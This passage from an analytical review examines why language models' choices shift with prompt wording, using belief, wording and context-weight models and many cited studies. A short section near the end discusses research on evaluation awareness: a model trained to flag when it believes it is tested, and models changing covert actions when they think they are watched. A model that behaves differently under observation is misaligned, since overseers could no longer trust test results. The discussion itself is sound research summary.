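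A mixture with fixed proportions can produce cycles but not a framing effect, because it is a fixed probability distribution over utilities, which the earlier proof covered. The wording could therefore change the choice rates only by changing the proportions. For example, if one prompt led the assistant to follow honesty 60% of the time and the other two values 20% each, it would choose A over B 80% of the time instead of 67%.

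Chawla and colleagues use the same proportions for all four wordings of their prompt, and their main result holds within a single wording. The result is therefore evidence against a single utility, but it doesn't show that wording changes what a model prefers.

### Prices that no single utility explains

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested numerical answers instead of choices. Companies and researchers sometimes give a model a description of what a customer wants and ask how much that customer would pay for something. The paper used two kinds of query. In an *item query*, the model is given a description of one flight, apartment or hotel and estimates the most the customer would pay. In an *offer-pair query*, it is given descriptions of two items with their listed prices and estimates how much the second price would have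 to change to make the customer indifferent between them.

If a model's answers to two questions about the same choice come from one utility, they have to be consistent. Suppose a model says that a customer would pay up to $400 for flight A and $460 for flight B, and the listed prices are $300 and $320. The customer would be $100 better off buying A and $140 better off buying B, so the price of B could rise by $40 before she became indifferent. If the model's average answer is $10 when asked directly how much the price could rise, no single set of values for the two flights fits all its answers.

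The researchers also checked whether the difference between offers A and C, measured directly, equaled the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Finally, they searched for the set of values that best fit all the average answers, and checked whether the remaining error was larger than chance would produce.

Across six models, Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies that repetition didn't remove, particularly between the two kinds of query. The test assumes that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price, which could be false if a high price leaves the customer short of money for other things. Otherwise it allows each item to have any value. The test concerns a model's judgments about a customer, so the model's own preferences could in principle be more consistent.

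A fixed mixture can't explain these results either. Suppose a model values flight B at $40 more than flight A in half of its answers and at $80 more in the other half. The average gap between its two item answers is $60, and if the listed prices are equal, its average answer to the offer-pair query is also $60. Any mixture with the same proportions for both queries passes the test, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

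Something must therefore change between queries, but it needn't be a framing effect in the strict sense. An item query and an offer-pair query are different questions, not equivalent descriptions of the same options, so a mismatch between them violates what Gold and List call procedure invariance. Also, only the offer-pair query includes listed prices, and a model might take a high price as a sign that a hotel is better than its description suggests.

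## The view that prompts carry evidence and models respond to the world they infer

A model that takes a high price as a sign of a good hotel infers something the prompt doesn't state. It could also draw inferences from wording, because writers choose their words for reasons, and those choices are evidence about the writer's situation. If a model values an option differently under two equivalent descriptions, it may have inferred two different situations and applied the same utility function to both.

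In the general formula for $V(d)$, this view takes the description out of the weights and leaves it in the probabilities:

$$V(d) = \sum_s p(s \mid d) \sum_i w_i(s)\, v_i\big([d](s)\big).$$

On this view, a model may give honesty less weight when a user is at risk than when the user is safe. But if two equivalent descriptions leave the model with the same beliefs, it has to give both the same value.

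The idea applies to language models at least as well as to people. A model learns from an enormous amount of text whose writers chose their words, so it has had ample opportunity to learn which wordings go with which situations.

### Information leakage

Psychologists developed this account to explain framing effects in people. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with ground beef, which people rate more highly when the label says "75% lean" than when it says "25% fat". On this account, shoppers infer from "75% lean" that most beef is less lean, and from "25% fat" that most beef is less fatty. The usual explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations.

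In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), Sher and McKenzie define two descriptions as *information equivalent* if nobody can infer anything relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. Two descriptions can specify the same outcome in every state without being information equivalent. Sher and McKenzie argue that a framing effect is evidence of irrationality only if the descriptions are information equivalent.

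*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which speakers' wording gives clues about the situation and listeners pick them up. In one, each participant had a full cup and an empty one and poured water between them until both held the same amount. When the experimenter asked for the "half-empty" cup, people were more likely to hand over the one that had been full. In another, people describing a research team's record mentioned its successes more often if the team was strong. This helps explain an earlier finding that people gave a larger budget to a team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50.

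These experiments don't show that the inference causes the difference in ratings. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) tested whether it does with 414 students, who imagined recruiting a basketball player for a college team. In the first two groups, some students read that he made 40% of his shots last season, and others that he missed 60%. The first group rated his value to the team from 0 to 10, and the second estimated how often a typical player scores. Each student in a third group read both figures, along with an estimate from someone in the second group, and then rated him.

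| Group | "Made 40%" | "Missed 60%" |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after one wording | 4.93 | 3.42 |
| Estimate of a typical player's shots made | 42% | 49% |
| Rating after both wordings and another student's estimate | 5.50 | 4.46 |

For the third group, the columns show which wording the other student had read. Everyone in this group read the same description of the player, but the estimates they received produced a gap of 1.04 points, compared with 1.51 in the first group. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. The scenario called the player's record "quite unusual", which Leong and colleagues say may have made the effect larger.

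If people use the wording to infer something they don't know, those who already know it should react to the wording less. In a second experiment, Leong and colleagues gave 364 people a six-question quiz about professional basketball. Using a statistical model, they estimated the difference between the "made" and "missed" wordings at 2.27 points for people who got every answer wrong and 0.56 for people who got every answer right. For a medical treatment described by survival or by death, the difference was about 2.4 points regardless of basketball knowledge. However, an unplanned analysis found the pattern only among women. Men showed no framing effect for basketball at any level of knowledge.

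People don't always regard this sensitivity to wording as a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants whether a patient should let her doctor's choice between saying "80% cured" and "20% remain sick" influence her. They showed participants a pie chart of the results to make it obvious that the two figures agree. Just over half thought it would be in her interest to be influenced.

### A wording that raises the inferred risk

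Suppose the assistant with bad news receives a prompt that gives no figure for the user's risk. The prompt could state that nobody knows whether the user is safe, or that nobody knows whether the user is at risk. The two versions are equivalent, because every user is either safe or at risk. But someone who has noticed something worrying may be more likely to write the second.

Let 20% of users be at risk, and suppose that prompt writers use the second version for 60% of those users and for 10% of safe ones. Bayes' rule then gives the assistant's probability $r$ that the user is at risk:

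| Wording | Used for users at risk | Used for safe users | $r$ after reading | Telling / waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "whether the user is at risk" | 60% | 10% | 0.6 | 0.46 / 0.54 |
| "whether the user is safe" | 40% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.66 / 0.34 |

The assistant waits after the first wording in the table and tells the user after the second, using the same utility function both times. The proof that no state-dependent utility can represent a framing effect doesn't apply here, because the assistant's beliefs differ between the two wordings.

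The link between wording and risk has to be strong. A wording must be six times as common among users at risk as among safe users to raise $r$ from 0.2 to 0.6, and four times as common to raise it to 0.5, where the assistant is indifferent.

Bayes' rule also requires the assistant's estimates after the two wordings, weighted by how often writers use each, to average to the risk it started with. Writers use the "at risk" wording 20% of the time and the "safe" wording 80% of the time, and $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.2$, the starting risk. If these are the only two wordings and one raises the assistant's estimate, the other has to lower it. An assistant that raised its estimate whichever wording it read would not be treating the wording consistently as evidence.

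Here it is sensible for an assistant to give something up to learn which wording a prompt will use, though this seemed odd when we counted the wording as part of the state. The wording is now evidence about the user, so choosing after reading the prompt is worth $0.2 \times 0.54 + 0.8 \times 0.66 = 0.636$, compared with 0.62 for telling every user.

Bourgeois-Gironde and Giraud formalize this kind of inference in *Accounting for Framing-Effects*. They use the Bolker–Jeffrey model of decision, largely because its preferences apply to propositions, whereas those in Savage's model apply to acts. In the Bolker–Jeffrey model, the value of a proposition is the average value of the possible worlds in which it is true, weighted by how likely each would be if the proposition were true. "The assistant tells the user" and "the assistant tells the user after someone has chosen to mention risk" are different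 propositions, worth 0.62 and 0.46 in the example. A reader who values them differently is responding to what the speaker's choice to mention risk implies.

### The same choices from a change of weights

A change in the weights could have produced the same behavior. Keep $r$ at 0.2, and suppose that the words "at risk" multiply the assistant's utilities by 0.5 if the user is safe and by 3 if the user is at risk:

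| | Belief shift | Change of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the user is at risk | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Tell / wait, user is safe | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.35 / 0.15 |
| Tell / wait, user is at risk | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.9 / 2.1 |
| Total for telling | 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46 | 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46 |
| Total for waiting | 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54 | 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54 |

The factors 0.5 and 3 are the new probabilities divided by the old ones (0.4/0.8 and 0.6/0.2). The same substitution turned assistant A into assistant B, but here it is applied to one assistant before and after a change of wording. The assistant's choices alone therefore can't show whether the new wording made it think danger was more likely or made it care more about danger it considered equally likely.

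The reverse doesn't hold, because some changes in the weights produce behavior that no change in $r$ could. Suppose the assistant can also tell the user now but soften the news, which scores 0.9 on honesty and 0.4 on care. With the original weights, softened news is worth 0.75 if the user is safe and 0.55 if the user is at risk, compared with 0.7 and 0.3 for blunt news, so the assistant prefers to soften the news at every value of $r$. If a new wording leads it to give the news bluntly, the weight on honesty would have to be above 0.8.

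A defender of the belief account could reply that the words changed a different belief. Perhaps the assistant now thinks this user dislikes soft language. Adding a state for such users would make the account fit the choices again, and one can always add another state. Without independent reasons to expect a particular inference, the account can fit any pattern of choices, much as a utility that depends on the wording can.

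### Moral judgments of the same quarrel

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, changed the telling of 2,939 real quarrels and recorded how often models changed their verdicts. The stories came from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" (AITA), where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models chose between blaming the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or declined to give a verdict. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each story in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the new versions and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict.

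Three of the rewrites were surface edits, such as mentioning that the weather was warm. Two changed the point of view. One turned the story into a third-person account of "the main person", and the other kept the first person but removed the forum's slang, so that "AITA for..." became "Am I at fault for...". The other six, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva call persuasion edits, added or substituted a sentence meant to shift the blame.

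| | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion edits | Disagreement in three identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the last column as the noise floor and conclude that surface edits do little beyond noise. The comparison slightly understates their effect. The last column counts stories on which any of three runs disagreed, while the others compare a single run with the majority of three. If a model gave a stray verdict 5% of the time on every story, three runs would disagree on about 14% of stories, but a further run would differ from the majority only about 6% of the time. Surface edits therefore probably have a small effect of their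 own, most clearly for GPT-4.1. The effect of changing the point of view is far above the noise by either measure.

The belief account predicts the weak effect of surface edits, since the weather is no evidence about who was at fault. But several of the persuasion edits state new facts. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" gives information about the narrator's past, and "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" describes other people's opinions. Either sentence could reasonably change a judge's mind. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that these edits mix new evidence with rhetoric, so the 10.8% isn't a measure of framing effects.

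One edit meant to persuade models to side with the narrator had the opposite effect. A man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him. Across all the stories, this kind of self-defense raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. A model that simply sided with the user would have blamed the narrator less often. The result makes more sense if the models inferred from the sentence that the narrator was ignoring his own faults.

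The point-of-view edits are harder for the belief account to explain. A first-person story comes from someone with an interest in the verdict, while a third-person story reads like a neutral report, so a careful reader might trust the third-person version more. That could explain why the models blamed the narrator alone less often. But neutral testimony against the other party should also be more convincing, yet the models blamed the other party alone less often too, and more verdicts went to everyone or no one. The first-person rewrite also changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person rewrite, and a change of narrator can't explain that effect because the narrator stayed the same.

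Removing the slang may have changed the question. A person can be at fault for an honest mistake without being an asshole, and "AITA" refers to a forum with its own standards. van Nuenen and Sachdeva also fitted the instructions to the format of each story, and they acknowledge that changing the point of view can alter how deliberate an action seems. So these edits are not a clean test of how models respond to equivalent descriptions. Still, the edits were meant to preserve the facts, and they changed verdicts more than twice as often as the edits that openly added evidence.

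van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they asked for the verdict. With 100 of the original stories, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, which sets up the conversation, changed 22.5%. With no instructions at all, the models gave free-form advice, and 55% of the verdicts that a classifier extracted from it were different. The stories in this part of the study included an equal number with each of the four kinds of blame, so borderline cases were more common than in the full set. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

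Some of this could still be inference. When the models gave free-form advice, the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone dropped from 38.2% to 9.2%, and the models may have inferred that a person who tells a story without asking for a verdict wants comfort. But it is hard to think of a fact about the quarrel or the user that would explain why GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts when the same instructions moved to the system prompt.

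### Tests and real users

A model can also form beliefs about whether it has a real user. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested. The sign appeared in 14.8% of its answers to messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Adding a statement that the interaction was an evaluation raised this to 62.1%. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the statement raised it from 5.0% to 94.3%.

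A statement in the prompt that the answer is going to an evaluator makes a claim about the world rather than redescribing the task. The same reply can have different consequences in a test and in a real conversation, so a state-dependent utility function can assign it a different value in each. If a model believes the statement and changes its behavior as a result, it is responding to the state it believes the world is in, even if that belief is false.

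A statement in the prompt also doesn't seem to settle what a model believes or does. On a set of tasks called Agentic Misalignment, the sign appeared in only 0.4% of answers even after the statement. Donnelly and colleagues built this behavior into the model, so its size is weak evidence about ordinary models. The earlier studies they cite on such models had mixed results. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, while another found at most small effects on their answers.

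A scenario can be evidence of a test even if the prompt doesn't mention one. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in practice. A model that knows this could reasonably suspect that it is being tested when it is given such a task.

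Here is how that could mislead a researcher. Suppose the assistant gives a 0.6 probability to a real user being at risk, so it would wait. In a test there is nobody to harm, so suppose it then applies the weights it uses for a safe user. If $t$ is the probability it gives to being in a test,

$$V(\text{tell}) = 0.46(1 - t) + 0.7t,$$
$$V(\text{wait}) = 0.54(1 - t) + 0.3t,$$

and telling is better whenever $t$ is above 1/6. A researcher who makes a scenario more dangerous to see whether care gains weight may find that the assistant becomes blunter, because the danger also makes the scenario look less real.

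### When the wording supports no such inference

McKenzie and colleagues say that information leakage can explain a framing effect only if the circumstances that lead speakers to choose a wording also justify the choice that listeners make. The "at risk" prompt meets this condition, because worry about a user leads people to mention risk and is also a reason to wait.

McKenzie and colleagues doubt that the wording of the disease problem carries evidence about which program is better. Each version of the problem describes both programs in the same terms, so it needs explaining why describing lives saved would be evidence for the sure program. Mandel proposes that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which makes the sure program look better, and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die", which makes it look worse. McKenzie and colleagues reply that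 the same effect occurs in gambles with money, where this reading is implausible.

Language models show the effect too. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested six models on four choices of this kind, about a disease, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each in both wordings. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the prompt described losses.

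In some conditions the models could first read two, three or four of seven cards with further facts about the options, such as cost and timing. If the wording matters because it hints at missing facts, supplying facts should shrink the gap, as knowledge of basketball did for the quiz-takers. GPT-4.1's gap shrank as predicted, from 62 points without cards to 11 with two and 4 with four. But most of the cards counted against the gamble, which could push a model towards the safe option under either wording. The format of the prompt also changed when cards were available, so the drop between no cards and two may not be due to the facts.

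GPT-4o-mini's results don't fit this view. Its gap fell from 60 points to 36 with two cards, then rose to 59 with three and 66 with four, while the prompt format stayed the same. The additional facts left less to infer from the wording, yet the wording's effect grew as the number of cards rose from two to four.

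## The view that models respond to the wording itself

GPT-4o-mini's growing gap suggests that some prompt sensitivity has nothing to do with inference. A word such as "harsh" or "die" might change how much a model values an option even if it leaves the model's beliefs alone. In the general formula for $V(d)$, this view takes the description out of the probabilities and keeps it in the weights:

$$V(d) = \sum_s p(s) \sum_i w_i(s, d)\, v_i\big([d](s)\big).$$

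On this view, a model can assign different values to two equivalent descriptions even when it predicts the same outcomes from both. This is framing in the strict sense, and no utility function that depends only on the state of the world can represent it.

A clean demonstration needs two equivalent descriptions that carry no evidence relevant to the decision, and a model that recognises them as equivalent.

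### A vote on who survives

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports one of the largest effects of wording on language models. Wang and Zhang asked 82 models from 11 families to choose between A and B in a vote that can kill people who choose B. Each model answered each of two wordings 20 times, in separate conversations, for a total of 3,280 responses.

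In the first wording, every living human has to choose A or B. You survive if you choose A, and you die if you choose B and fewer than half of all people do the same. The second wording describes groups instead. If more than half of people choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than half choose B, everyone survives. In both versions, everyone will learn the results, and the question is what the model would choose if it were a living person.

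The models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the first wording and 68.8% of responses to the second. Some responses gave no clear choice, and leaving them out widens the gap slightly, to 4.5% against 76.5%. The size of the effect varied between families:

| Family | Chose B, first wording | Chose B, second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 0% | 85.0% |
| Claude | 0% | 71.4% |
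| GPT | 8.9% | 71.1% |
| Gemini | 0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek | 25.0% | 35.0% |

Only DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance. If the two texts are equivalent, neither a fixed utility with random error nor a fixed mixture of orderings can produce differences like those of the other models.

Wang and Zhang argue that the two texts are equivalent, because in both a person dies only by choosing B when B is in the minority. This is right except at an exact tie. The first text implies that people who chose B survive a tie, since half is not fewer than half, while the second text doesn't cover ties. The second text also leaves readers to assume that people who choose A survive when A wins, and it doesn't mention that all of humanity is voting. A tie among billions of people is too unlikely to explain the gap, so the texts are nearly equivalent.

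The belief account can plausibly explain this too, though. How other people will vote is part of the state, and a model may reasonably assume that they are reading the same text. If the second wording leads more people to vote for B, it makes B safer.

The shift in beliefs needn't be large. Suppose a model values every life equally, including its own, and thinks every split of the vote is equally likely. If it chooses B, it has a 1/2 chance of dying because B loses, so the expected loss is half a life. With $N$ other voters, its vote has about a $1/N$ chance of deciding the result, in which case it saves about $N/2$ people who chose B. The expected gain is also half a life, so the two options are tied. If the second wording lowers the probability that B loses to 1/4 without changing the chance of a deciding vote, the model should choose B. The same shift wouldn't justify choosing B for a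 model that cared only about its own survival, because choosing A is safe whatever the others do.

Another possibility is that the models didn't notice the equivalence. The first wording states outright that A is safe, but a reader of the second has to work this out. In an exploratory comparison, Wang and Zhang separated responses that came with a reasoning trace from those that didn't:

| | Chose B, first wording | Chose B, second wording |
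|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning (1,278 responses per wording) | 5.4% | 81.1% |
| With reasoning (362 responses per wording) | 0.3% | 25.4% |

The gap is 76 points without reasoning and 25 points with it. The theory of Blume and colleagues would predict a smaller gap with reasoning if it helps a model see that the texts are equivalent. But the two rows probably contain different models, so the difference may not be due to reasoning. Even with reasoning, models still chose B in a quarter of their responses to the second wording.

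Wang and Zhang caution that their study is observational and can't show that a particular training method makes a model family sensitive to framing. Their comparison between wordings is stronger, because they controlled which text each model read. Its main limitation is that it uses only one pair of texts, about an imaginary vote.

### Rewritten dilemmas

A much larger set of texts comes from Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*. They collected 24,070 problems with two options each, covering moral dilemmas, medical triage, cases from the US Supreme Court and conflicts between social roles, such as a judge's duties and a parent's. Other language models then rewrote the problems in three ways:

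- *Value-tinted narration* retells the scenario so that it draws attention to a particular value, such as security or care for others, without naming it.
- *Temporal framing* presents one option in terms of its short-term consequences and the other in terms of its long-term ones.
- *Vividness* turns one option into an action scene and leaves the other unchanged.

Each rewrite was meant to push the model towards the option it had originally rejected. Hwang and colleagues measured framing sensitivity by the *flip rate*, the share of problems on which the model's choice changes. To reduce noise, they took the majority of ten answers to each prompt. They also measured the flip rate for ordinary paraphrases, which were not meant to slant the text. The table gives this rate in brackets.

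| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Temporal framing | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Value-tinted narration changed about twice as many choices as paraphrasing did. If the rewrites preserve all the facts, this is strong evidence that the models respond to emphasis. Hwang and colleagues had a language model check every rewrite, and three human annotators rated a sample highly for preserving facts.

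Some of the rewrites nonetheless change the facts. In one published example, which received the highest possible quality score, the original story is about sacrificing a child to prevent a disaster that "might" end human civilization. In the rewrite, the disaster is certain and the sacrifice is the only way to prevent it. A model that became more willing to sacrifice the child would be responding to higher stakes, which a state-dependent utility can represent.

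Temporal framing has the same problem by design, because a benefit this week and a benefit in several months are different outcomes. It had its largest effect in medical triage, where Llama changed 78.8% of its choices, compared with 42.2% after a paraphrase. Who gets treated first should depend mainly on how urgent each patient's needs are, so a model has good reason to react when a text presents one need as immediate.

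Varying vividness comes closest to changing the wording alone, and it changed no more choices than paraphrasing did. The study's best test of framing therefore gives the least support to the idea that slanted language sways the models. The paraphrases may be better evidence for the wording view, since they changed between 11% and 23% of choices on average, though some of those changes must be noise.

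### An attempt to correct the sensitivity

Hwang and colleagues also tried to make the models less sensitive, using a method called VALIGN. It works through both the prompt and the *hidden state*, the list of numbers a model computes internally as it reads text.

The method first instructs the model to set aside urgency, vividness and emotional pull, and to decide by core values. It then nudges the hidden state in a direction taken from the model's internal activity when it is asked what values guide its decisions. Finally, it removes from the hidden state the four directions along which temporal framing and vividness had changed it most.

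| Average flip rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 21.1% |

The correction more than halved Llama's flip rate but barely changed Mistral's. Simpler remedies did worse. Telling the models to evaluate the problem objectively raised their flip rates to between 50.7% and 53.1%, roughly what one would expect if the answers before and after the rewrite were unrelated. Hwang and colleagues attribute such increases partly to the instructions changing the models' answers to the original problems.

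A lower flip rate isn't always an improvement, because a model that ignores urgent language may also ignore real urgency. On the role conflicts, which have correct answers, the correction lowered Mistral's accuracy after value-tinted narration by 18.8 percentage points, to 42.1%. It raised Qwen's accuracy after temporal framing by 16.5 points, to 71.4%. If the rewrites had affected only the weights and the correction had only restored them, no model's accuracy should have fallen so far. The correction seems to have also removed some useful information, or replaced one bias with another.

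### Preferences for labels

Another way to isolate the effect of wording is to have models choose between words or numbers without describing a situation. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of numbers, common American first names or invented city names. They used 50 versions of the question, such as "Which of these two names do you prefer?", and showed each pair in both orders.

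The models chose the larger number 70% to 79% of the time. When only one of two first names started with a vowel, they chose that name 60% to 76% of the time. They also favoured names popular for babies born in 2020 over names popular in 1960.

The title refers to a weaker result about sound. "Bouba" is a made-up word with soft sounds, and "kiki" is one with sharp sounds. Names with a larger share of soft sounds won 53% to 62% of the time. To test for chance, Blumer and colleagues also ranked the names at random, and one random ranking favoured soft sounds 58% of the time. The preference for names that start with a vowel is better evidence, since those names won only 40% to 48% of the time in the random rankings.

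A model that prefers one label to another is valuing the description. Invented cities have no climate, history or inhabitants, so a model that prefers one invented city to another can only be responding to the names and their associations. The model values $d$ even though there is almost nothing that $[d]$ could be.

A preference for some baby names over others is not in itself a framing effect, because the name is part of what is being chosen, so a child called Olivia and a child called Kirk are different outcomes. A model may also favour recently popular names because it predicts that the user will like them. To test for a framing effect, an experimenter would have to attach the names to identical options, for example by calling the same treatment plan "Olivia" in one prompt and "Kirk" in another.

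If the preference carried over, it would matter most in close decisions. In a Bradley–Terry model, an option that wins 75% of the time has a utility about 1.1 higher than its rival's. Adding 1.1 to the utility of one of two equally good plans would raise its share of choices from 50% to 75%, but if that plan was already ahead by 3, its share would rise only from 95% to 98%. Labels could therefore affect many choices between similar options while barely changing a ranking of very different outcomes, which would fit the high correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found.

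The wording of the question also mattered. When asked which of two names it "would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the one that comes first in the alphabet, which is a sensible answer if the question is about order rather than preference. But "Please identify your preferred option" also produced unusual results at times, and Blumer and colleagues could find no clear reason. For names and numbers, answers differed between versions of the question by reliably more than chance in four of the five models, all except Gemini 3 Flash. These differences violate procedure invariance rather than description invariance.

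### How a model could learn to value words

A model learns from text in which wording and evaluation go together. Writers tend to call a reply "harsh" when they disapprove of it and "frank" when they approve, so a model that predicts text well has to associate the two words with different judgments. Wang and Zhang suggest that framing effects could come from training text in this way, but they didn't test the idea.

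The association between a word and what it usually describes can be useful evidence. Suppose half of all replies are rude, and writers use "harsh" for 80% of the rude ones and 20% of the polite ones. A reader who sees only the word "harsh" should think the reply is 80% likely to be rude. If the prompt also quotes the reply in full, the reader can judge its rudeness directly, and the label adds little or nothing. A model that still marks the reply down because of the label is relying on the association after it has stopped being informative.

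The belief account and the wording account can share an origin, because in both the model has learned which words accompany which situations. But only a model that has learned to value a label itself should keep reacting to it when the prompt already supplies the relevant facts.

Training on human ratings could teach the same habit. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their judgments. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people rate equivalent texts differently, the reward model can learn to score them differently too, and the language model can learn to favor the wording that scores higher.

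Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such ratings often don't reflect settled preferences. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, they found three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

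The familiar reply also applies to people. Ignoring an alarm is not quite the same act as disabling a shutdown system, and "maximise power output" may sound like ordinary engineering to a layperson. That rater may not have realised that both requests were dangerous.

Other cases are harder to defend. One question was about how a security researcher would reverse-engineer an app without exploiting any weaknesses. In another, the writer asked for the steps to reverse-engineer an app and said they were studying penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Someone rated the first question 93 for harm and the second 12, although only the first rules out exploitation.

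Noise accounts for some of these differences. In PRISM, another dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ratings differed by at least 15 points in almost 20% of the PRISM comparisons between identical or nearly identical items, and by more than 15 points in about 29% of the equivalent pairs in PluriHarms. The datasets involve different tasks, so the gap between these figures isn't a reliable estimate of the framing effect, but the comparison suggests that much of the inconsistency would occur without any change of wording.

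A reward model also can learn a framing effect from inconsistent raters only if they shift in the same direction, as the readers of the lung cancer figures did. If ten people rate the first wording 40 points higher and ten others rate the second wording 40 points higher, the averages are equal and there is nothing systematic to learn. The share of large differences doesn't show which way the raters shifted.

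Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which about 13% of participants scored equivalent content inconsistently when its wording changed slightly. They didn't design the survey as a controlled experiment, and they leave open how much inconsistent ratings affect the models trained on them. Human ratings are thus a plausible source of framing effects in language models, but Ghafouri and colleagues didn't trace any model's framing effect to the ratings.

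## The view that each context brings its own set of value weights

Reddit threads, news reports and school essays reflect different values, so a language model that has learned from all of them may have several sets of value weights, with the context determining which set it uses. Let $c(d)$ be the kind of context that the model associates with the text $d$. On this view,

$$V(d) = \sum_s p(s \mid d) \sum_i w_i\big(c(d)\big)\, v_i\big([d](s)\big).$$

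Chawla and colleagues also found signs of several orderings inside one model, but the proportions in their mixture are the same for every prompt. On the context-weights view, the weights depend on the prompt, so a model can be consistent within each context and still change its preferences when its task changes.

On this view, a model values two equivalent descriptions equally if they leave it with the same beliefs and it associates them with the same context. Otherwise it can value them differently, so the view allows framing effects without requiring them. If every prompt counted as a separate context, the view could fit any pattern of choices, much like a utility function that depends on wording. It yields predictions only if there are few contexts and each covers many prompts.

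### Shard theory

*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, develops an account of values along these lines, mainly for people. A *shard* is an influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, gives an example of how a shard forms. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. The person then becomes more likely to have such thoughts in similar situations.

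Someone who has learned in this way for years has many shards, and the active ones push towards different plans. A friendship shard may strongly influence what the person does at a party and have almost no effect on how they fill in a tax return. An interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023) was introduced with the question of whether advanced AI will coherently optimise one utility or have "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

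Training on human ratings could produce something similar in a language model, because it strengthens whatever computation led to a highly rated answer. If raters reward bluntness in code reviews and sympathy in conversations about grief, the model can learn both habits, each in its own setting. The training doesn't require the model to give honesty the same weight in both.

According to LessWrong's wiki entry on *shard theory*, a reinforced shard is more likely to trigger again "when given similar cognitive inputs". In a language model, the hidden state is the natural candidate for such an input. On this interpretation, the text produces a hidden state, which activates some shards more than others, and neither the world nor the text activates a shard directly.

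Texts that mean the same thing may not produce the same activations. In the example of the blunt and gentle replies to the poet, suppose the weights are proportional to the activations of an honesty shard and a kindness shard. A prompt about a poetry competition activates them at 6 and 3, so honesty has a weight of 2/3 and the blunt reply ranks higher. A paraphrase that also produces 6 and 3 leaves the ranking unchanged, but one that produces 5 and 4 lowers the weight of honesty to 5/9, and the two replies tie. The weights can also stay the same when the situation changes, if prompts about a competition and a funeral produce similar hidden states.

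Shard theory doesn't specify how similar two inputs must be to bring the same value weights, so it can't predict which paraphrases will change the weights. It suggests that the weights should vary mainly with features that distinguished kinds of situations during training, such as the kind of text the model is writing.

### The same choices in five kinds of writing

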